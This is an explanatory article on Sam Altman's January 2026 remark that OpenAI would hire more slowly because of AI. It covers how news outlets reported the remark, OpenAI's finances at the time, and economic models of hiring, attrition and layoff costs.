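# Sam Altman's January 2026 warning against hiring fast and then laying people off because of AI

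## What Altman said on 26 January 2026, and the setting

On 26 January 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company would add staff much more slowly than before because artificial intelligence (AI) allowed fewer people to do more work. He hoped other employers would not hire in a rush, find out that AI could do much of the work, and then have to lay people off. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, sells AI systems to the kind of employer he was advising. His advice mostly concerns white-collar jobs in fields such as software, finance, marketing and customer support.

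Altman was speaking at a live-streamed "town hall", a question session with people who build products on OpenAI's technology. Towards the end, a participant who gave his name as Oleg pointed out that OpenAI still had openings for software developers on LinkedIn, and asked how its job interviews had changed in recent months or years. Altman talked about how fast the company would grow before he answered the question about interviews.

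### The answer

Wallstreetcn's *"We really messed up"! Ultraman rarely live-streams "reflection"* (2026) contains a full transcript of the session. ("Ultraman" is Altman, whose name is often spelled in Chinese the same way as the Japanese superhero's.) The transcript was translated from English into Chinese and back, so it is a good guide to what Altman covered and in what order, but not to his exact words. English-language news reports are more reliable for his wording, and their quotations match where they overlap.

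Altman began by saying that OpenAI would continue to hire software developers. But he said it was planning to "dramatically slow down how quickly we grow" because "we'll be able to do so much more with fewer people" (Gairola, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring*). In the transcript, he calls this a first for OpenAI and adds that every other company and start-up is thinking about the same thing.

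He then said that most companies were held back by internal policies that make no provision for a workplace where most colleagues are AI, and that adapting would take some time. Earlier in the session he had described an "overhang" between what AI models can do and what most people manage to get out of them, and had called it "huge and growing", according to Serious Insights' *Intelligence Too Cheap to Meter*. Altman did not connect these remarks to the warning that came next, but they help to make sense of it. An employer whose policies keep AI out sees no change in its need for staff at first and goes on hiring, but may then find that the need drops all at once. If AI entered offices as fast as it improved, the need would change a little each quarter and the employer could adjust.

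Altman said OpenAI should not "hire super aggressively", then realise that "all of a sudden AI can do a lot of stuff" and that it needed fewer people. He hoped other companies would not do so either. Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace* also quotes the consequence he described, a "very uncomfortable conversation". Wallstreetcn's transcript adds "layoffs" in brackets after this euphemism, and it is hard to see what else he could have meant. A layoff is the dismissal of workers because the employer no longer needs their jobs or can no longer afford them, whatever the quality of their work. In Altman's account, the mistake that leads to layoffs is overhiring, which means taking on more people than the company will need once demand or technology changes.

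Altman said the right approach for OpenAI was to "hire more slowly but keep hiring". He did not believe the company would ever have zero employees. He thought that for a long time it would have a gradually rising number of people getting a lot more done, and he expected the same of the economy as a whole. His forecast for the economy is a far larger claim than his hiring advice, and he gave no argument for it in this answer.

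### Slower growth, a freeze and a cut

A company's headcount, the number of people it employs at a given date, depends on departures as well as hires. Take a company with 1,000 employees, 100 of whom will leave over the coming year by their own choice or through retirement. The usual word for such departures is attrition. The company has four options:

| Policy | Hires | Attrition | Layoffs | Headcount after a year |
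|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | 500 | 100 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Slower growth | 200 | 100 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Hiring freeze | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Cut | 0 | 100 | 200 | 700 |

Altman announced slower growth, and Gairola reported that OpenAI was not introducing a hiring freeze. A freeze halts new hiring, often including the replacement of people who leave, and shrinks the company without layoffs. In the example, net growth (hires minus departures) falls from 400 to 100, but the company still hires 200 people and ends the year larger.

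Altman warned against hiring fast and then laying people off. Suppose the company grows quickly to 1,400 people and then learns that, with AI, it needs only 1,100. If it stops hiring and waits a year, attrition at the same rate will account for 140 of the 300 extra people, and it will have to lay off the other 160. If it can't wait, it will have to lay off all 300. If it had grown slowly, it would already be at 1,100 without having laid anyone off.

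Altman spoke of slowing both OpenAI's growth and its hiring, which are different quantities. Between fast and slower growth in the example, hiring drops by 60% and net growth by 75%. Growth can also mean either the number of people added or the percentage increase. If the fast-growing company, now at 1,400, adds another 400 people in its second year, its growth rate falls from 40% to about 29%, even though it added as many people as the year before. Checking whether OpenAI kept to its plan requires knowing which measure Altman meant, and he did not say. He also gave no target, number of hires or start date for the slower pace. He said OpenAI would still hire software developers but did not mention researchers, salespeople or support staff. This vagueness mattered less than two months later, when Fortune (2026) reported on plans to double the company's headcount.

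### The interview and the "fully AI company"

When Altman got to Oleg's question, he admitted that OpenAI's interviews had changed less than they should have. He thought interviews for software engineers had been bad for a long time and were becoming even less relevant. He wanted to sit candidates down with a task that would have taken one person two weeks a year earlier, and watch them finish it in 10 or 20 minutes. Stellar Moments' *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026), a written summary of the recording, instead describes a task that one person could not have done in two weeks. It also presents the test as OpenAI's new interview, but in the transcript Altman describes it as something he would like to introduce.

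Two working weeks of eight-hour days come to 4,800 minutes, so a candidate who finishes in 20 minutes is working 240 times as fast as last year's engineer, and one who finishes in 10 is working 480 times as fast. Those figures shouldn't be applied to a whole company, because an interview task has a clear brief and a result that somebody can check on the spot. An OpenAI employee at the town hall said colleagues could keep Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running more or less indefinitely on a specific task they understood well, but if they asked it to start a company, it would be much harder to verify whether the work was any good. The employee advised breaking large jobs into pieces that either the agent or its user could check.

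By March OpenAI had changed its interviews only in part. *Inside OpenAI* (Ojstersek, 2026), which draws on a conversation with Sulman Choudhry, the head of engineering for ChatGPT, describes tests of candidates' AI literacy as "still in a pilot phase". Meanwhile, the company had introduced a different interview that it found very informative. Without preparation, candidates work with the interviewers on a problem that calls for an AI product, discussing what the product should do, what systems it would need and how to design them. This tests judgement and a feel for what AI models can do, and does not much resemble a race through two weeks of work. It does fit another answer Altman gave at the town hall, when a student asked which skills people should learn. He named initiative, a knack for generating ideas, resilience and adaptability, and said that these would matter more than any specific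 skill. He thought "Go learn programming" was no longer obviously good advice.

Altman ended his reply to Oleg by asking more generally whether companies in future would employ fewer people alongside a lot of AI colleagues, or whether the winners would have no people at all, just a rack of processors. He hoped for the first but saw many reasons why it might be the second. He said companies that did not adopt AI aggressively would "eventually just be outcompeted by a fully AI company", one without the "silly policies that prevent big companies from using AI". The wording comes from *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers* (Tarre, 2026), which has an ellipsis where the transcript gives a second condition, that companies also have to work out how to hire people who can use the tools well.

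With the missing condition included, Altman's remark fits his advice on hiring. A company should bring AI in quickly, add people slowly, and choose people who are good with AI. On this view, a company that hired less but changed nothing else would still lose to a competitor with no staff. Without the condition, Altman seems to be telling companies to replace people as fast as they can, minutes after telling them to keep hiring.

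OpenAI stands to gain if companies take this seriously. Altman acknowledged that the message sounded self-serving, but said he thought it was important because a world in which fully AI companies drove out the rest would be very unstable for society. The following week, at a summit held by the network equipment maker Cisco, he sounded more at ease with the prospect. "I think we'll see full AI companies," he told his interviewer, adding that he often thought through how OpenAI could become one, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI's Altman on fully AI companies, open source, infrastructure* (2026). It is not obvious how that fits with OpenAI gradually adding staff for a long time, though he may have had a more distant future in mind.

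### Demand for engineers and the Jevons paradox

The session had opened with a related question from Twitter. The questioner asked whether the world would need fewer software engineers if AI made code much faster and cheaper to write, or whether cheap custom software would raise demand so much that engineers would still have work for decades. The questioner mentioned the Jevons paradox, named after the British economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. Each unit of work took less coal, so steam power became cheaper, and people found so many new uses for it that total coal use rose. More generally, the paradox occurs when making something cheaper to produce raises its use so much that total spending on its inputs rises.

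The main input in software is engineers' time. Suppose a program used to take one engineer ten months and AI cuts that to two. Total work then grows if customers order more than five programs for every one they used to order, and shrinks if they order fewer. Economists express this condition through the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If prices fall in proportion to engineering time, total engineering work grows only if the elasticity is greater than one.

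The paradox may or may not occur in a given market, and nobody can know in advance that it will occur in software. Serious Insights explained it as the principle that greater efficiency "often increases total consumption rather than reducing it". That is a fair description of output, but the effect on engineers' work is more contentious. If customers order three programs instead of one, and each takes a fifth of the labor it used to, consumption of software triples while the work for engineers falls by 40%.

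Altman's reply was optimistic. "I think what it means to be an engineer is going to super change," he said, as quoted by Tarre. He expected engineers to spend much less time typing and debugging code, and more time getting computers to do what people want. He said every earlier improvement in programming tools had let more people take part and had produced more software, and he saw no sign that demand for software was slowing. He guessed that people would come to rely on software written for one person or a very small group, and keep adapting it to themselves. If that counts as software engineering, he said, demand for it will increase greatly, and a larger share of world GDP will be created and consumed this way.

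That "if" matters because, by this definition, an accountant who has an AI system build a tool for her own spreadsheets is doing software engineering, even though no employer has hired an engineer. In its editorial summary above the transcript, Wallstreetcn omits the condition and reports that Altman predicted a significant increase in demand for engineers. Stellar Moments was more careful, noting that more people doing engineering is different from current engineers keeping their current jobs, and that Altman's company was slowing its hiring at the time.

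The two positions are compatible, because each company can add engineers slowly while the number of people who make software grows fast, if many of the newcomers work for themselves or in jobs with another title. Altman's other forecasts that day suggest that more people could work this way. He said that by the end of 2026, anyone with a good idea and $100 to $1,000 to spend on running AI models would be able to create software that used to take a team a year. He expected the cost of AI at the level of GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, to fall at least a hundredfold by the end of 2027. People who can make software this cheaply might not need an employer, or even colleagues. Altman saw this as a chance for people the economy had treated unfairly, but he also worried that AI could concentrate power and wealth, and thought that preventing this should be one of the main goals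 of policy.

### The audience, Codex and the job market

Altman had announced the event on X the day before as a town hall for "AI builders", whose feedback OpenAI wanted as it started work on a new generation of tools. He called it an experiment with a new format, as ASCII.jp (2026) reported. It began at 4 pm in California, which was the morning of 27 January in Asia, and the recording lasts 59 minutes. OpenAI's forum page for the event, *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman*, describes a conversation with builders "from across the AI ecosystem". Those who spoke included technology chiefs of software companies, a YouTuber, students from Stanford and Berkeley, and a man who had just left a London university without finishing his degree to join Y Combinator, the start-up programme that Altman once ran. Most of the questions were about products. Nobody pressed Altman on his hiring plans, and the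 next speaker, a filmmaker, asked about human creativity.

Many of the people in the room were already working with Codex, a coding agent that takes a goal, writes code and runs commands on the user's computer through a series of steps, asking for approval unless the user tells it not to. Altman said that when he first tried Codex, he was sure he would never give it unsupervised access to his machine. After about two hours he turned the approvals off, because its actions seemed reasonable and approving each command annoyed him, and he never turned them back on. He said everyone at OpenAI had their own way of working with it. The agents were still far from dependable for everyone, and one questioner complained that even simple chains of tasks often crashed after five to ten steps. Altman worried that failures, though rare, could be catastrophic, and that convenience would lead people to trust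 such tools before anyone had built the necessary security.

Days before the town hall, Altman had promised a month of new Codex releases. So his claim that smaller teams could do more was both a judgement about his own company, where staff used the tools early and heavily, and the main selling point of the products he was about to release.

The American job market was weak at the time. Job openings were well below their 2022 peak, and unemployment among people in their early twenties was well above the rate for the whole workforce, even though the unemployment rate excludes students who aren't looking for work. AI can hardly explain the whole fall in openings, because they peaked during the hiring rush after the pandemic, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

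Companies' own explanations for hiring cuts and layoffs are of limited help. Tangermann, who attributed OpenAI's hiring slowdown to financial strain, wrote that businesses that cut back on hiring often cited their heavy investments in AI. But Altman complained in March that "almost every company that does layoffs is blaming AI", whether or not AI was the reason, according to Fortune (2026). Blaming AI for layoffs that would have happened anyway is called AI washing.

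Slow hiring is a gentler alternative to layoffs for people who already have jobs than for people in their early twenties. In the example, the company that chooses slower growth lays nobody off, but it hires 200 people instead of 500, and the other 300 are not counted in layoff figures. How many of those 300 are young depends on whom the company still wants to hire. Choudhry told Ojstersek that new graduates and former interns remained an important part of recruitment at OpenAI, at a time when many other companies had shifted to hiring only senior engineers.

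## How news outlets around the world read the remark

Business Insider, an American news site, picked Altman's answer about hiring out of an hour of questions mostly about products and reported it. Tangermann, writing for the technology site Futurism, credits Business Insider. Other outlets worked from earlier reports or from the recording, and coverage soon split into quite different stories based on the same few sentences. One story was that OpenAI needed fewer people because its technology worked so well, and another was that it was running short of money.

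What readers learned depended a good deal on how much of the session the reporter used. Altman forecast demand for engineers in his reply to the opening question and discussed hiring near the end, so a reporter who covered only the hiring answer missed the forecast. Summaries of the whole session had to fit in more than twenty questions and could easily omit the words "keep hiring".

### Two halves of one position

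Gairola, writing for the American financial news site Benzinga early on 27 January, focused on the reason Altman gave, that AI lets OpenAI's staff do more, so the company can grow more slowly. She also reported that OpenAI would keep hiring. According to a note at the end of the article, Benzinga produced part of it with AI tools and editors reviewed it. The quotations match those in other outlets.

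The Ukrainian IT news site dev.ua put more weight on what Altman was not announcing. Its article, *Sam Altman said OpenAI plans to "dramatically slow" its hiring pace*, opens with his assurance that OpenAI had not "frozen" hiring and was not, at this time, completely replacing people with technology. Gairola also reports that he stressed there was no freeze. In the transcript, Altman does not use that word, but he says that OpenAI will keep hiring and that he does not believe it will ever have zero employees. The two reports paraphrase him so similarly that they may well draw on the same earlier article.

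The paraphrase is fair, though "at this time" sounds more ominous than Altman did, since he expected OpenAI's staff to keep growing gradually for a long time. dev.ua then reminded readers that he had previously said the jobs AI would destroy were not "real jobs", and that whole categories of work, such as customer service, might disappear. Ukrainian programmers reading the article would have learned that OpenAI was still hiring, but they might still have worried about their jobs.

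Altman said OpenAI would "dramatically slow down how quickly we grow", but he said only that hiring would go "more slowly". Gairola, Tangermann and dev.ua applied "dramatically" to hiring. A company can cut its net growth sharply with a milder cut in hiring, so Tangermann's headline that OpenAI is "slashing" its hiring pace goes further than Altman did.

The reporters who covered the whole session left out different details. Tarre, whose outlet IT Brief UK serves IT managers, turned to headcount only after software jobs, marketing, model prices and biosecurity. He reported the slower growth and the reason for it, but not that hiring would continue. He was careful to write that Altman expected more demand for "people who can tell computers what to do", which includes many people who would never call themselves engineers.

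Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news outlet, left OpenAI's hiring slowdown out of its summary, although the transcript underneath includes it. The summary's headline quotation, "We really messed up", is about the quality of GPT-5's writing. Under a heading announcing that demand for engineers would rise, Wallstreetcn said Altman predicted more software engineering "positions". A position is a job with an employer, which Altman had not promised. Anyone who read only the summary would have thought that Altman expected a hiring boom for engineers.

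In Malaysia, Siakap Keli ran the story under a headline about something else, *Sam Altman Keluarkan Amaran "Code Red"* ("Sam Altman issues a 'code red' warning"). The article combined the hiring plans with OpenAI's struggle to make a profit. It quoted Altman's reason for the plans, that OpenAI could do more with fewer workers, but did not mention that the company would keep hiring.

| Report | Country | Headline | Main reading | "Keep hiring"? | Demand for engineers? |
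|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gairola, Benzinga | United States | "… Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring …" | AI makes staff more productive | Yes | No |
| Tangermann, Futurism | United States | "… Slashing Its Hiring Pace as Financial Crunch Tightens" | OpenAI is short of money | Yes | No |
| Tarre, IT Brief UK | United Kingdom | "Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers" | AI makes staff more productive, at many companies | No | Yes, in a broad sense |
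| dev.ua | Ukraine | "… plans to 'dramatically slow' its hiring pace" | Slower hiring, but no freeze | Yes | No |
| Wallstreetcn, summary | China | "… writing code will no longer be important" | Engineers' work changes and demand for them rises | No | Yes, as jobs |
| Siakap Keli | Malaysia | "Sam Altman issues a 'code red' warning" (translated) | OpenAI is short of money and under pressure from rivals | No | No |

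Leaving aside Wallstreetcn's transcript, none of the six outlets reported both that OpenAI would keep hiring and that Altman saw no sign of falling demand for software, the two reassuring parts of what he said. A reader who saw neither could reasonably have concluded that he was announcing the end of hiring in his industry.

Digit, an Indian technology site, read the remark as a warning to job seekers. Altman was advising employers, and he did not tell anyone to avoid OpenAI or software. Still, his plan to grow more slowly was bad news for applicants, because it meant fewer openings for the same number of candidates. None of the six reports mentions how he wanted to change interviews, which was the most useful thing he said for applicants. Tarre came closest to giving them practical help by including Altman's advice on skills.

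### Was OpenAI short of money?

Tangermann began with OpenAI's finances and got to the town hall only in his fourth paragraph. In December, Altman sent his staff a "code red" memo urging them to focus on improving ChatGPT as competitors gained ground. In January, the company announced that ChatGPT would carry ads, which Altman had called a "last resort" in 2024. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter and planned to spend well over $1 trillion on data centres in the coming years. Some experts thought it could run out of cash within 18 months, whereas Google could pay for its AI out of established businesses. Tangermann wrote that "maybe it's not surprising" that OpenAI was slowing down.

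Tangermann argued from circumstances and hedged his conclusion, writing that the slowdown "could be indicative of a tough time ahead". But he quoted the warning about companies that hire too fast and left out the statement that OpenAI expected to do "so much more with fewer people", so his readers could not weigh his argument against Altman's own explanation.

There are good reasons not to take that statement on trust. It also advertised Codex, and admitting that money was tight would have alarmed customers and investors. An executive who wanted to slow hiring because of both AI and costs would naturally mention AI, the more flattering reason. Both reasons could also be real, since a company that can do the same work with fewer people saves on salaries even if it has plenty of money.

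Salaries are small next to OpenAI's other costs, which weakens the money explanation. In February the company expected to use up $665 billion in cash by 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026). Spread evenly over the five years from 2026, that is $133 billion a year. Even if each additional employee cost $1 million a year in cash, a generous assumption for most jobs, hiring 1,000 fewer people would save $1 billion a year, less than 1% of the annual outflow. Most of the money goes on computing. OpenAI expected to spend nearly $440 billion on training models by 2030, and its costs for inference (running the models for users) had quadrupled in 2025.

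So hiring fewer programmers could do very little to reduce OpenAI's need for cash. The company might still have wanted to hire fewer, because it could stop advertising jobs quickly, while contracts for data centres run for years. Investors may also take restraint in hiring as a sign of discipline elsewhere.

On 27 February, a month after the town hall, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before their contribution. The new money would bring that to $840 billion, and the three investors would own about 13% of the company. Buyers had valued it at $500 billion in a sale of existing shares the previous October.

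OpenAI also reported that January and February were on track to be its best months ever for new subscribers, though Tangermann had written in January that subscriber growth was stalling. Both could be true if growth had picked up around the turn of the year, but OpenAI also had good reason to sound confident while it was raising money. The prediction that OpenAI would run out of cash within 18 months had assumed that it could not raise enough, and investors were evidently still willing to fund it.

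Amazon had firmly committed only $15 billion, The Decoder reported. The other $35 billion depended on conditions that OpenAI did not disclose. According to the technology news site The Information, OpenAI would have to list its shares on a stock exchange or achieve "artificial general intelligence", usually understood as AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work. Without the $35 billion, the round came to $75 billion.

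OpenAI had also just raised its forecast of the cash it would need by $111 billion. Even the full investment would only have covered that increase, leaving the $554 billion gap the company had already expected. In 2025 it kept 33% of its revenue after the direct costs of providing its services, below its target of 46%. Some of the new money would also flow back to the investors. OpenAI buys chips from Nvidia, and as part of the deal with Amazon it agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over eight years, twice the maximum Amazon might invest.

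By its own forecast, OpenAI would depend on outside money until 2030. Tangermann was right to point this out, but it doesn't mean the company could not afford to hire. A deal of this size takes time to arrange, so OpenAI was probably already in talks with investors when Altman spoke. Both thrift and a story about small teams doing more with AI would have appealed to them. The funding announcement promoted Codex as a way to create software "that once required a full engineering team".

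Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, relayed a Financial Times report that appeared less than eight weeks after the town hall. A company planning to hire that many people can't be under lasting pressure to save on salaries. OpenAI could still have been briefly short of money, holding back on hiring in January, raising funds in February and being ready to hire in March. The plan is harder to reconcile with Altman's explanation, because AI did not become any less useful in those eight weeks. If it allowed OpenAI to manage with fewer people in January, it should have done so in March too.

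The two explanations predict different hiring patterns. If AI was the reason, OpenAI should have slowed hiring most in the teams AI helps most, such as software development, and continued to do so after the investment. A shortage of money would also have slowed hiring in departments that get little help from AI, and the slowdown would have faded once the money arrived. Altman gave no breakdown by department that would have let reporters check this in January. Tangermann's explanation remains possible, but his headline stated it more confidently than the evidence allowed.

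### From one company to everybody's job

Altman was asked about jobs at OpenAI, a young company that makes unusually heavy use of its own tools. Gairola began by reporting him as saying that AI allows "companies" to produce more with smaller teams. Tarre wrote that many companies would face similar decisions as AI took on "larger portions of knowledge work". Tangermann thought that years of aggressive hiring across the AI sector might be ending abruptly.

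They had some grounds for this, since Altman said in the same answer that every other company and start-up was also thinking about slower growth. He is well placed to know what start-ups think, having run Y Combinator, but he named no companies and gave no figures, and companies that think about a slowdown may not carry one out. He also extended his forecast for OpenAI to the whole economy, but that forecast was that staff numbers would rise slowly, so a report that mentions only slower hiring leaves out the expected growth.

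"Knowledge work" is Tarre's term, but Altman had touched on the subject earlier in the session. When a founder asked him about the pay gap between men and women, he replied that AI would push prices down strongly, partly because of its progress in work people do at a computer. In another answer, he said people were beginning to automate sales and marketing with some success. These remarks support a story about office work in general, but they concern costs and tasks, and he did not say how many people companies would employ once the tasks were cheaper.

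He also described limits that count against the idea of AI replacing workers. When a questioner complained that building a product had become easy but finding customers was still hard, Altman agreed that finding them would remain hard, because human attention is scarce however cheap software gets. He thought current models were still far behind people in creativity, intuition and judgement. The mathematicians who got the most out of AI were deeply involved in the work and kept steering it away from unpromising paths. He compared this to the period after the computer Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, when a person choosing among a machine's suggested moves could still beat the machine alone.

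Altman acknowledged that in chess that period soon ended. He could think of no reason in principle why AI would not eventually catch up in judgement as well. He therefore took the same view of research as of companies, saying people were needed for now without promising that they would be later. A report that covers only half of this view will make him sound either optimistic about jobs or certain of mass unemployment.

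Siakap Keli also quoted his prediction about the "fully AI company" but, like Tarre, left out the condition about hiring people who are good with AI. In its version, companies have to learn to use the tools properly.

### A private event and an old memo

WebProNews, an American business and technology news site, wrongly reported that Altman made the remark at a private event held by Greylock, a venture capital firm. He made it in a public live stream, knowing that customers, competitors and reporters were listening. The mistake matters because executives may be franker with investors in private, so a remark leaked from such a meeting would be better evidence of OpenAI's real reasons.

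Politicians use "town hall" for a meeting with voters, but in American companies it often means a meeting where managers address the whole staff. Tangermann wrote first about a memo to employees and then about a town hall, without saying who was there. A reader could easily take both for internal communications and wrongly imagine Altman telling his own staff the news.

Siakap Keli got the timing wrong. It opened with the "code red" as a warning Altman had issued over profits and competition, and presented the slower hiring as part of the same news. The code red memo was already weeks old. Fortune's *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (2025), which covers OpenAI's strategy under the code red, appeared on 17 December, almost six weeks before the town hall. Tangermann also opened with the memo, but dated it to the previous month.

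Siakap Keli also reported that Altman had revealed a search for a more sustainable business model. In the transcript, he doesn't say this or discuss OpenAI's profits. A reader who knew the remark only from this report would find the financial explanation obvious, because Altman seems to give it himself, but it came from the journalists' account of the company's finances.

### Layoffs in the same week, and later headlines

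Pinterest and Amazon both announced layoffs in the week of the town hall, but neither Altman nor any of the six reports mentioned them. Tangermann did discuss the remark in the context of fears of rising unemployment and businesses hiring less.

The layoffs illustrate Altman's warning only if the companies had hired people whose work AI then made unnecessary. A company can also cut jobs because sales are weak, or because it hired too many people for reasons unrelated to AI. At a summit in India in February, Altman said that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they "would otherwise do", but that AI really was displacing people in other jobs (Rogelberg, 2026). He did not know what share of layoffs each group made up.

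Headlines about Altman became cheerful over the following months. eWeek's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ Predictions* (2026) reported that he told an audience in Sydney in May that he was "delighted to be wrong" about how quickly AI would displace workers. Entry-level white-collar jobs had not disappeared as fast as he had expected. He later told CNBC in an interview that the companies using AI most aggressively were often hiring more people. In India, Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More* contrasted this with his 2025 warnings that some jobs could vanish.

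Altman said he had changed his mind about the speed of job losses. His view on whether companies would keep hiring had changed less than the headlines suggest, since he had already said in January that OpenAI would keep adding people and that he expected the same of the wider economy. He did change the role he gave to AI. In January it was the reason OpenAI could grow more slowly, but in the CNBC interview he associated it with companies that were growing. Both can be true, because a company with rising sales may need more people even if each of them gets more done. But successful companies tend to have money for both new technology and new staff, so hiring by heavy users of AI does not show that AI is the cause.

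## Why a company might hire slowly when it expects AI to do more of the work

Altman did not say how many people leave OpenAI each year, how likely AI was to take over a given job, or what a layoff costs. Some arithmetic and standard economics are enough to reconstruct the reasoning behind his advice and work out when it holds.

### How far attrition can shrink a company

An employer that expects to need fewer workers can get part of the way through attrition. Headcount follows a simple rule, in which the quit rate includes retirements:

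headcount next year = headcount × (1 − quit rate) + hires

If AI reduces the number of employees a company needs from 1,000 to 800, and 10% of its employees quit each year, the company can shrink without layoffs by hiring nobody. It will have 900 employees after one year, 810 after two, and 800 after about 2.1 years. But if the need falls to 800 within one year, only 100 people will have quit by then, and the company will have to lay off another 100.

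The result depends heavily on the quit rate:

| Quit rate | Years to shrink from 1,000 to 800 without layoffs | Layoffs if the need falls within one year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 | 150 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 100 |
| 15% | 1.4 | 50 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 0 |

In *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks* (2009), the economist Nicholas Bloom cites quit rates of 15% to 25% a year in American data from the early 2000s, so a 10% annual quit rate is a cautious assumption.

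Whether a company has to lay people off depends on when its need for workers falls as well as how far. If the need falls by 50 jobs a year for four years, the company hires 50, 45, 40 and then 35 people, ends up at 800 and lays off nobody. If the need stays at 1,000 for three years and drops to 800 in the fourth, a company that has replaced everyone who left must lay off 100. A company whose need is still growing, as Altman expected of OpenAI, can avoid layoffs more easily, because it only has to avoid growing past the level it will need later.

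Employees also leave departments that have no surplus jobs. Suppose all 200 surplus jobs are in a customer support department of 400. In one year, 40 people leave support and 60 leave other departments. If support staff can fill those 60 vacancies, the company still needs only 100 layoffs, but if none of them can do the other jobs, it needs 160.

A company that suspects it will suddenly need fewer people can slow hiring a year early. If it leaves this year's 100 vacancies open, it begins next year with 900 people, attrition brings that down to 810, and it lays off 10 people instead of 100. But those 100 jobs stay empty for a year, and if AI then turns out not to be ready, the company has given up that work without any benefit.

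### Hiring now or waiting a year

Whether it makes sense to wait before hiring depends on how likely AI is to make the job unnecessary. Let v be the value a worker adds in a year beyond their pay, c the cost of hiring and training someone, F the cost to the company of a layoff, and p the chance that AI makes the job unnecessary next year. The company looks two years ahead and values a dollar next year as much as a dollar now. It can fill the job today, or wait a year and hire then if it still needs someone.

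| | The job survives (chance 1 − p) | AI makes it unnecessary (chance p) |
|---|---|---|
| Hire now | 2v − c | v − c − F |
| Wait a year | v − c | 0 |
| Advantage of hiring now | v | v − c − F |

The hiring cost drops out of the first column of the last row because the company pays it either way, this year or next. (This assumes that v is larger than c, so that hiring in the second year still pays.) Weighting the two advantages by their chances gives

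(1 − p) × v + p × (v − c − F) = v − p(c + F)

so hiring now beats waiting when v > p(c + F). The company loses v by leaving the job empty for a year. By filling it, the company runs a risk p of wasting the hiring cost and paying for a layoff as well.

If the worker adds $40,000 a year above pay, hiring costs $30,000 and a layoff costs $70,000, the threshold is p = 40,000 / 100,000 = 0.4. At p = 0.2, hiring now is worth $20,000 more than waiting, and at p = 0.6 it is worth $20,000 less. These amounts are made up, and the threshold is especially sensitive to the cost of a layoff.

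Most of this caution comes from the chance that the job won't last. A company that had to hire now or never would hire at any p up to about 0.45, because the worker would earn it money on average. Between 0.40 and 0.45, hiring now is still profitable on average, but waiting is more profitable because in a year the company will know whether it needs the worker. The value of keeping that choice open, which economists call option value, is small here.

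Adding a 10% chance that the new worker quits after a year raises the threshold only from 0.40 to 0.41, because a resignation may spare the company a layoff but also wastes the hiring cost.

The rule leads to slower hiring rather than a freeze because some jobs are safer than others. If p is 0.2 for 200 of the example company's vacancies and 0.6 for another 100, the company fills the 200 and leaves the 100 open, which roughly matches hiring "more slowly".

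### Labour as an investment

The model simplifies an old line of research. In 1962 the American economist Walter Oi called labour a "quasi-fixed factor" because part of its cost does not vary with the amount of work done. In a passage quoted by the economist David Glasner in *Walter Oi and the Productivity Puzzle* (Uneasy Money, 2016), Oi separates hiring costs such as recruitment, which don't make a worker more productive, from training costs, which do. An employer pays both at the start, so it has to consider what the worker will be worth in later years as well as today.

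*The Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor* (Oi, 1983) restated the theory as an equation. A company hires until the value of what one more worker produces equals the expected wage plus a yearly share of the fixed cost. Ignoring interest, a fixed cost of $30,000 comes to $3,000 a year if the job lasts ten years and $15,000 a year if it lasts two. So a company that expects AI to cut a job short needs a new worker to produce more each year to justify the cost, even if AI cannot do any of the work yet.

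Once a company has spent money hiring and training a worker, it keeps that worker as long as the output is worth more than the wage. It will therefore keep some employees it would not hire today, and a company with many of them will stop hiring well before it starts laying people off. Oi thought that training specific to one employer mattered only in firms with a thousand or more workers. If he was right, Altman's advice applies less strongly to start-ups.

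Bentolila and Bertola (1990), in *Firing Costs and Labour Demand*, modelled companies that pay to dismiss people, using values chosen to fit the largest European economies. They found that firing costs discourage firing more than hiring, and slightly raise average employment in the long run. In the hire-or-wait model, a higher firing cost F can only discourage hiring, because the model leaves out existing employees, who are less likely to be laid off when F is higher.

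Bentolila and Saint-Paul, in *A Model of Labour Demand with Linear Adjustment Costs*, found that firing costs reduce both hiring and firing, and can either raise or lower average staffing. They assumed that a bad year doesn't predict another, so a company may sensibly keep workers and wait for better times. A job that AI can do is much less likely to come back, so the company has less reason to keep the worker but the same reason not to hire.

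Bloom added uncertainty in a model where a company hires only when business is good enough, fires only when it is bad enough, and otherwise does neither. When uncertainty rises, business has to be better before a company hires and worse before it fires, so more companies do neither. Their workforces still shrink because people keep leaving. When uncertainty doubled in the model, wages would have had to fall by 25% to leave companies as willing to hire as before.

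Bloom studied short shocks, such as the one after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In his simulation, half of the extra uncertainty disappears within two months, and companies have caught up on hiring after about half a year. Uncertainty about AI could last for years. He found that a permanent difference in uncertainty affects the thresholds even more, and in that case there is no obvious moment for companies to start catching up.

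### What a layoff costs the employer

Besides severance pay, which is easy to see, F includes the cost of losing people who keep their jobs and then decide to leave. *Keeping your headcount when all about you are losing theirs* (Trevor and Nyberg, 2008) compared layoffs and resignations at companies in several industries. According to a press release quoted in Managerial Econ's *The Hidden Costs of Layoffs* (2008), the study covered about 200 companies, and those that laid off just 0.5% of their staff had an average turnover rate of 13%, which was 2.6 percentage points higher than at companies without layoffs.

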